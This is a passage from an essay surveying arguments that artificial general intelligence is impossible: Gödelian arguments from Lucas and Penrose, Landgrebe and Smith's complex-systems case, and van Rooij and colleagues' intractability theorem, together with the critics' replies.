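3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
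4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains both, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Penrose infers that F is sound from the supposition and from his confidence in his own reasoning, so he no longer has to examine F and judge its soundness, which is what Lucas does.

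Chalmers objects to that confidence, which enters at step 2. Drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, he shows that if I am certain that my reasoning is sound, I fall into contradiction whether or not I am a machine. The contradiction comes from the sentence S, "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would believe something false. Since I know that I am sound, I can conclude that I do not believe S. But that is what S means, so I now know that S is true and therefore believe it. The formal version needs only modest further assumptions, such as my being able to do basic arithmetic and draw simple logical inferences about my beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that we may be sound but cannot know it with certainty.

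Penrose answered by applying "sound" only to statements of the form "this computation never stops." Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form because it means that a program searching for an exception would run forever. Gödel sentences also have this form, but statements like S do not, so Chalmers's contradiction no longer follows under this restriction.

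It is much less clear that Penrose's own argument survives the restriction, because he also has to reason about the truth of "I am F". According to the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. He adds that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or bring in further assumptions. Johannes Stern reports in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. He found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but it exploits what he regards as a pathological feature.

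Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's book, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property, which Penrose corrected in later printings. Both men agreed that the errors did not decide the matter. Feferman mainly objected to treating mathematicians as formal systems, since they reach their results by trial and error and by insight. He already agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

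### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or there are absolutely undecidable problems, questions that no person could ever settle. The logician Roman Kossak writes that Gödel believed both claims, but Hao Wang, who recorded many conversations with Gödel, reported that he rejected the second.

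Suppose that some sound algorithm F captures everything that people could in principle prove. Then G(F) is true but F cannot prove it, so no person could prove it either. Nobody could prove its negation, because the negation is false. G(F) is therefore absolutely undecidable. To reach Lucas's conclusion, one would have to show that people can in principle settle every mathematical question, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to think they can.

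The disjunction concerns an idealised mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner takes "the mind cannot be mechanized" to mean that no idealised machine has exactly the same mathematical outputs as an idealised human mind. The idealisation is essential because actual people will only ever write down finitely many theorems, and a program could print any such list without understanding it. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, no comparison between real mathematicians and real machines could reveal the gap they argue for.

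In a second paper, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal theory called DTK with the unusually flexible notions of truth and provability that Penrose's new argument requires. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but neither of its halves is. The problem with Penrose's argument may therefore be too deep for a cleverer version to fix.

### Two recent results

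In September 2025, Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California used Gödel's method to reach a narrower conclusion. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at a human level all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at a human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

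In the simplest case, the system A must determine whether a given program will stop, and A always finishes running. Suppose a program P runs A on P's own code. If A outputs that P stops, P loops forever, and otherwise P stops at once. An accurate A cannot output that P stops, because P would then loop forever. P therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can never output the correct answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar limits for planning, for determining whether a route exists through a network, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

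They do not claim to separate people from all AI systems, and the proof would not support that claim. The person outdoes A by assuming that A is accurate, and a second AI system could make the same assumption and give the same proof. The same method also works against people. A program could be set up to run forever if Alice predicts that it will stop, and to stop if she does not. Alice cannot correctly predict that this program will stop, though everyone watching her can. The theorem also allows for a system that reasons as well as we do but occasionally makes mistakes, which is roughly what Turing had in mind.

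In *Provability of Consistency*, a November 2026 preprint, the logician Sergei Artemov claims to undercut Lucas and Penrose altogether by showing that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Con(F), a single sentence about all numbers, is stronger than what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by consistency, which was an infinite series of separate statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of a contradiction, 1 is not, and so on.

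Logicians already knew that Peano arithmetic can prove each of these statements. Artemov describes a procedure that produces the proof for any given number, and he shows that Peano arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works. For a given derivation, the procedure measures how complicated its formulas are, uses a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity, and checks that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it cannot be one of the lines. No single definition of truth within Peano arithmetic covers all formulas, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(F).

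If Artemov is right, Lucas was wrong to suppose that machines cannot establish their own consistency. But Peano arithmetic still cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so premise 3 stands. Artemov also describes a contrived procedure that passes the same formal test without giving any real reason to believe the system is consistent, and he rules it out by an informal judgement about which proofs are genuine. Lucas could reply that machines lack this kind of judgement. Artemov answers that logicians also rely on informal judgement when they take Con(F) to express consistency. He published the underlying proof in a journal in 2025, but his wider claims are new and contested, and the objections of Putnam and Chalmers do not depend on them.

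### What AI mathematics shows

Machines now produce a good deal of advanced mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. The 97.6% is for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch released after finding errors across the benchmark. Software marks only the final answers, so a high score does not guarantee a valid proof for each one.

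In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means what the manuscript claims. The other manuscripts have no Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician Vincent Runge (2026) asserts that AI systems are better than the best human mathematicians at proving and validating results, but this is his opinion and not a measured result.

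A machine's success at proving theorems could not refute Lucas or Penrose. If people can prove a theorem from accepted axioms, some algorithm can also find a proof, if only by trying every possible proof in turn. Gödel's theorem rules out only an algorithm that proves all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods.

The results do count against Penrose's further claim, that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Chalmers had already said that without the Gödel argument there is little reason to believe this. The models run on ordinary digital computers, so whatever they do to find a proof is computable. If the manuscripts hold up, a large amount of original mathematics does not require non-computable insight. Applying known methods to a new theorem is still a computation, even though, as a defender of Penrose could object, the insight behind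 those methods may have come from human proofs in the training data.

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff (2026) conjectures that today's models mostly search among existing ideas and recombine them, and that they cannot introduce a fundamentally new kind of object. One of his examples of such a step is Gödel's decision to treat proofs as something that arithmetic could describe. Gangloff infers this limit from what the models have achieved so far, and it applies to systems of the current design, whereas Lucas and Penrose argued for a limit on every possible algorithm.

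## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and no algorithm can. Landgrebe and Smith make a weaker claim, that nobody will ever obtain a good enough model of the mind.

Neither man is hostile to AI as such. Landgrebe founded a German company that supplies AI to insurers and property managers, and both are optimistic about AI for narrow tasks. The argument against general AI that Landgrebe and Smith gave in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 has these steps:

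1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, which is roughly the brain and nervous system as the source of thought and behaviour.
3. To write that software, somebody would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
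5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general abilities of a crow. The second edition of their book (2025) kept the core argument and added a chapter on the status of physics.

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody would know what program to run to model a mind, however fast the computer. A truth table with a hundred statements is different, because everybody knows what the computer has to do, and a fast enough one could finish it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so their argument doesn't depend on a soul.

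### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A nuclear reactor is a logic system as long as it stays under control. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, explains the seven properties they give complex systems:

- The system evolves. Elements come and go, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear.
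- Its elements interact in ways that depend on what they are. Different molecules in a cell do different jobs, whereas a Newtonian system needs only quantities such as mass and velocity.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over its possible states do not predict its path.
- It is driven. A steady supply of energy, such as an animal's food, keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
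- It depends on context, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

Landgrebe and Smith write that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex. This makes step 4 hard to believe. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is chaotic, so nobody can predict a real one for long. But its equations take only a few lines, and a computer can easily produce the same kind of motion.

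They also describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that this makes step 4 true almost by definition. Step 5 then becomes harder to support, because they would have to show that human intelligence is complex in this stronger sense, not just that it has some of the seven properties. Simon doubts that the brain clearly has all seven, since researchers still debate how much chaos a healthy brain has.

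### Ergodicity and the gamble

The most precise part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the average of that quantity along one history approaches its average over all possible histories as the history gets longer. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one die rolled six thousand times and six thousand dice rolled once both average about 3.5. In a non-ergodic process, the average along a single history may never settle, or may settle on a different value.

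Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of a player who wins half the time is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round.

Suppose four players start with $100 each and between them get the four possible results of two rounds. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average.

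The gamble shows that an average over many people can be misleading about any one of them. But those few lines of arithmetic model the gamble completely, so it is not evidence that non-ergodic processes resist modelling. A program could even use the model to play well, by staking only a quarter of the player's wealth each round. The factors then become 1.125 and 0.9, and the typical player gains about 0.6% a round.

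Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurring patterns that a model needs. On this view, the obstacle to modelling is the lack of recurring patterns rather than non-ergodicity. They would then have to show that human behaviour and its surroundings contain too few such patterns, but much of life does recur, including grammar, traffic rules and the symptoms of common diseases.

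### From the gamble to training data

The argument connects ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples, but the developer wants a low error on cases the model will meet later. Statistical theory relates the two errors if both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution, which is a fixed set of possible cases with a fixed probability for each.

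Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the distribution in training. Low error in training then does not guarantee low error later. Such a shift occurred during the pandemic, for example, when people's shopping habits became very different from those that programs had learned before 2020.

However, a non-ergodic process need not have a changing distribution. For example, a bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly. The average over all the coins is 50% heads, but each coin's own average settles at 70% or 30%, so the process is non-ergodic. The bag stays the same, though, so the next draw comes from the same distribution as the draws used to train a program.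 After a hundred tosses, the program can identify the kind of coin with almost no risk of error. Distributions can also shift for reasons unrelated to ergodicity, as when a hospital uses a program trained on another hospital's patients.

Even if the distribution does change, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail. It may still do well because the new cases share enough structure with the old ones, and developers can retrain it or give it new information. People have no guarantee either. An experienced doctor who moves to another country has learned from different cases, but most of what they know still applies.

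Landgrebe and Smith also claim that no relevant training data could ever be available for practical intelligence, the mostly unconscious know-how behind skills such as riding a bicycle. This is too sweeping, since cameras and sensors can record skilled movement, and a robot can generate data by practising. It is harder to say whether such data could ever be sufficient.

### Does an AGI need a model of a person?

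Rapaport objects mainly to step 2. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk doing multiplication without emulating the clerk. Rapaport argues that AGI needs only simulation, and that it need not simulate any particular person, because human abilities cover a range and a machine only has to perform somewhere within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

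Rapaport also thinks they demand too much accuracy. They write that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". No human driver offers that, and he would instead compare the total number of serious accidents. People also act on incomplete models of the world. He suggests that a model has to leave things out to be useful, since an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

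Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never required a perfect emulation. They claimed that our mathematics cannot capture any complex system, including whatever lets a foraging parrot master a new situation without trial and error, and that we therefore have no idea how to emulate such intelligence at any level of exactness. Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they answered that the blood flow that keeps neurons working is full of turbulence.

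This reply is hard to reconcile with what Landgrebe and Smith say elsewhere. Their *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. In 2026 they described LLMs as partial models too. So partial models of complex systems exist, and some are very useful. Weather forecasters have extended their useful range by about a day per decade. Chaos probably limits detailed forecasts to a few weeks, but nobody has shown that a similar limit rules out human-level performance.

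Landgrebe and Smith also argue that any approximation of a complex system drifts away from reality exponentially. This is a serious problem when predicting far ahead from a single measurement, but much less of one for a machine that keeps measuring. An autopilot can fly through turbulence without predicting each gust because it detects how the aircraft has moved and corrects for it.

Simon points out that nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI would have to be a new example of human-level intelligence, but it would not have to copy a particular person. He grants that producing one might still require modelling some complex system adequately, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it would.

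Simon adds that some digital systems may be complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. In the Game of Life, for instance, simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off and produce elaborate, changing patterns. Neural networks also show several of the seven properties during training. Landgrebe and Smith answered that producing output like a complex system's is different from creating such a system. But they define AGI partly as the ability to cope with the world's problems about as adequately as people do, and a machine could meet that definition through its output alone. Their answer would be a good one if they were asking, as Searle does, whether a machine really understands.

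### How a brain copes with novelty

If no model can capture a changing world, we need to explain how people cope with one. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. As materialists, they can't attribute this ability to anything outside physics. So at least one kind of physical system can cope with novelty, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model.

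Landgrebe and Smith could reply that engineers, unlike evolution, need a model to design something that meets its requirements. But engineers often manage without a complete one. Landgrebe and Smith told other critics that no mathematical model exists for how friction slows a car's tyres, and that tests of a machine need not be mathematical. Rapaport notes that their own examples of systems that resist full analysis include steam engines and computers, and people built both. LLM developers similarly choose a network and a training procedure, then learn what the result can do largely by testing it.

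Simon thinks the argument uses "cope" in two senses. If coping with a hurricane or a stock market crash requires an adequate model of it, then people do not cope. If people cope by using rough and often mistaken models, then such models are enough, and a machine could use them too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument he criticised was flawed but denied that it was theirs. They said that humans have no fixed environmental niche because our intelligence can be applied to any subject. This reply describes a remarkable ability but does not explain why only a brain could have it.

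The human brain can still fail badly in new situations, even after hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a long childhood. For example, a simple gyroscope tracks which way is up better than pilots who fly into cloud and trust their sense of balance. These pilots often become disoriented because the inner ear evolved for life on the ground.

In the 2024 symposium to which Rapaport contributed, Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings suggested that people might build artefacts that evolve. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a machine is by definition a logic system planned by humans, and that any future device would also be one. They thus defend their thesis partly by how they define "machine". Simon mentions neural organoids, programmable clusters of living nerve cells grown in a laboratory, which would have the seven properties even if no computer did. If such a device became intelligent,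 Landgrebe and Smith could deny that it was a machine, but people would still have made an artificial intelligence.

### In what sense is it impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what today's technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid, and what mathematics rules out in advance. They say they mainly mean the last kind of impossibility, and their example is the proof that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. Rapaport objects that they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith instead review the known modelling methods, argue that each fails, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that modelling such systems will never succeed.

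In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he did not expect one soon. He may be right about the difficulty, but Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

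Rapaport also found a passage that counts against Landgrebe and Smith in the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems. In it, Stefan Thurner and his co-authors reject the idea that complex systems can never be understood, and they call such systems "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith replied that the word refers to step-by-step processes in nature, not computer programs, and that nobody can work out the laws behind those processes in full. Their reading may be correct, but they still have no proof that minds are too complex to model.

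Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because they name no law that an AGI would break, whereas perpetual motion would violate established laws of physics. Nature also contains billions of intelligent brains but no example of perpetual motion.

### Dialogue before and after ChatGPT

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in full generality. They considered this mastery necessary for AGI. They said that no explicit model of dialogue existed to start from, and that the machine learning methods that had succeeded in translation could not be extended to dialogue. They expected useful results only in highly restricted contexts.

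They repeated the claim in the 2022 book, which came out only a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*. The book predicted that conversation machines would fail, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or by missing a pun.

LLMs now converse about almost any subject. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then had to pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular kind of person, 73% of the time. This does not refute the 2019 claim as worded, because five minutes of chat is not dialogue in full generality. But the chats went far beyond highly restricted contexts, and GPT-4.5 came from the kind of machine learning that Landgrebe and Smith said could not be extended to dialogue.

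They answered that ChatGPT had changed nothing. They say it is still narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material, which they admit covers a very large range. Their 2019 examples of narrow AI worked in restricted contexts, so the category has grown to include a program that can discuss most subjects people have written about. They also say that chatbots merely compute likely continuations without understanding them, and cannot sustain a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs. The point about understanding may be true, but their thesis predicts a gap in performance rather than understanding.

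They also give a mathematical answer, which is that nobody could collect the training data because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. But a network can learn without training on most of the possibilities. A standard exercise in machine learning uses 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Even in black and white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures of that size. A small network trained on the 60,000 still identifies more than 99% of new digits correctly, because real digits resemble one another.

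In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail tests if examiners kept renewing the material and withheld it from training. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, since chatbots can answer long requests, almost all of which are new sequences. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models still achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. For the prediction to test their thesis fairly, they would have to specify in advance how new a situation must be and how well people do in it.

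## The argument that a human-like mind cannot be learned from data in practice

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could collect the data needed to train a human-like mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that learning such a mind would take impossibly long even from perfect data. They present this argument as a mathematical proof, which they call the Ingenia Theorem.

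They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do. They deny only that anyone could find it by machine learning with a realistic amount of time and data.

### An engineer with perfect data

The engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples at will from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a question with a sensible answer. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, unlike text that companies collect from the internet. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists.

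Van Rooij and colleagues represent each situation *s* as a string of at most *n* binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation *s*. A program that picks a behaviour at random from B succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, that probability is 1%.

The problem, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K whose algorithm A satisfies

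Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A responds to a randomly drawn situation in a way that a person might. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, such as 1/*n*². In the example, a program would only need to be right slightly more than 1% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

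Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low because they want a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. If Ingenia can't meet even this standard, they reason, real engineers with worse data and higher ambitions can't succeed either.

### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much worse. This is how long a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need:

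| Size of problem | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.7 milliseconds | 39 billion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the last column. A computer a million times faster could handle a problem only about 20 units larger in the same time.

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Anyone can check a completed sudoku grid, for example, but filling one in may take many attempts (Quanta Magazine, 2023). The class NP contains the problems whose answers are easy to check, and the class P contains those that are easy to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Almost all experts believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In practice, they call a problem intractable if it is NP-hard. *Artifical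 intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) traces this convention to the early 1970s.

Mathematicians usually show that a new problem is hard by using a reduction, which proves that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also quickly solve an old one already known to be hard. Multiplication, for example, reduces to squaring, because *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4. To multiply 7 by 3, you square 10 and 4, subtract 16 from 100, and divide 84 by 4 to get 21. If multiplication were intractable, squaring would be too.

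### The proof

The old problem in the Ingenia Theorem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples that each consist of a string *x* of *n* binary digits and a label *y*, which is 0 or 1. The solver also receives a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts the label correctly.
2. No program of size at most *k*, however slow, predicts it with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

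The solver has to determine which is true. The extra term in the second case is negligible for long strings. With *n* = 400 and δ = 1/2, it is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

It can be hard to tell whether labels can be predicted perfectly or only guessed, because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program, as a good cipher does. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

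Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and set K equal to *k*. They would run the method several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one. In the first case, a perfect program exists, so the method would very probably find one that clearly beats guessing. In the second case, no program of that size can clearly beat guessing. They could therefore tell which case was true by checking whether the best program clearly beat guessing, which would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since it is not, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

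### Decoys

From this they infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They say the same of whole capacities such as language and perception, which people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not learn a mind piece by piece, because quickly learning and assembling the pieces would be a quick way of learning the whole. In a press release on ScienceBlog, Guest says we would run out of natural resources long before we got close.

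Van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them carefully. They think the theorem predicts the familiar pattern in which researchers claim a human-like ability and others debunk the claim with stricter tests.

The theorem requires a system to behave only slightly more like a human than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard. But an LLM's replies are very often ones that a person might give, whereas random strings of letters almost never are. Strict tests can show that LLMs differ from people, but they don't show that LLMs do no better than chance.

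A defender could answer that today's successes involve short, simple situations, and that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow. That is true, but it means the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to learn behaviour in situations as long and complex as the ones people face. NP-hardness concerns how fast the required computation grows, and it doesn't specify the size at which that computation becomes impractical.

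### Arbitrary data and human data

In the most detailed reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (November 2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that D changes meaning partway through the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human situations and behaviours when they describe Ingenia's task, but in the reduction they let it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction requires this generality because Ingenia's method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies.

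But a method might learn human behaviour and still fail on those other examples. Similarly, a device that could square only multiples of ten couldn't be used to multiply 7 by 3, because that would also require squaring 4. Even if multiplication were intractable, that wouldn't be evidence that such a device was impossible.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy says that if D can be anything, "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, because the problem is then to learn any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no method can do this.

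He also shows that the proof would rule out learning tasks that programs can learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so you could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by content, and "prove" that no program can learn to sort them. Programs have done this well since 2012. For readers who suspect that ImageNet might be intractable anyway, he gives the simpler example of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can plainly learn this, but the same argument would show that it can't.

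The claim to have found a lower bound fails for the same reason. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's, but having to handle every possible distribution makes it harder. Nobody has shown that her task is easier overall.

### A hard class with easy members

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class of such puzzles is NP-hard. His example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "A or not B or C", can all be satisfied at once. SAT is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if no condition has more than two alternatives, a version called 2-SAT.

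In 2-SAT, the condition "A or B" amounts to two rules: if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. A computer can follow chains of these rules from each statement. The conditions are impossible to satisfy only if the rules force some statement to be false if it is true, and true if it is false. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list of conditions, so a computer can settle a 2-SAT puzzle with a hundred statements almost instantly, although its truth table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

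NP-hardness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, it rules out an algorithm that quickly solves every case, but most cases that people care about may still be easy. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that someone facing a particular case can exploit a regularity in it, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem.

Some problems stay hard in practice, and cryptography depends on them. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbreakable. The argument therefore depends on whether human behaviour can be learned from data, as photographs can, or resists learning, as the output of a cipher does. Worst-case theory can't settle this, but the success of LLMs at learning ordinary language suggests that much of human behaviour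 can be learned.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that it is beyond repair. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, since a proof about D needs a precise description of it. They might try to show that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, which Guerzhoy says would be very interesting if true.

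A repaired proof might instead rely on some part of human behaviour that no method can learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that nobody can predict from examples. For instance, someone might encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random values used only once. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the pad, but neither could another person, so this would hardly be a gap between machines and people. People also have small working memories, so they write out the steps of complicated calculations on paper. If the training data include those steps, or the code for the algorithm, learning may become much easier. The proof would need a behaviour that is both unlearnable and important.

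The argument would also have to deal with inductive bias, since a method whose built-in preferences suit human behaviour might succeed where an unbiased search fails. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, says that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions, and in effect children do too. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, a child's brain is a learning algorithm that acquires human behaviour partly from examples, helped by preferences that evolution built in.

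None of this shows that machines can learn a human-like mind. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved the opposite of the theorem, and that we may never find the right inductive biases. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### The restatement of 2026

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still treated the theorem as established and wrote that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Van Rooij says in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that AI systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

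A footnote in the preprint limits the claim to performance across all domains, noting that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. The preprint also states that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably, while the printed version uses the weaker "cannot realistically".

Van Rooij and Guest do not answer Guerzhoy's objection there. The closest thing to an answer is in two earlier sources, the 2024 paper and a post by van Rooij on X. According to Guerzhoy, both imply that a restriction on D matters, namely that a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. He replies that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows distributions in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings, or in which a cryptographic function scrambles every situation into a "behaviour".

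Guerzhoy has since published his reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original theorem. In his workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which made it possible to find the flaw. He also raises a separate problem for the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use it. If the task is intractable and P ≠ NP, something exponentially unlikely must have happened here, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP.

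Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution had an easier task because it did not have to reproduce an existing pattern of behaviour, and whatever it produced would have counted as human. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it weakens the case for a permanent gap because engineers don't have to reproduce human behaviour either. An AGI has to match people's abilities but may otherwise act quite unlike them.

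## The arguments from body, life and meaning

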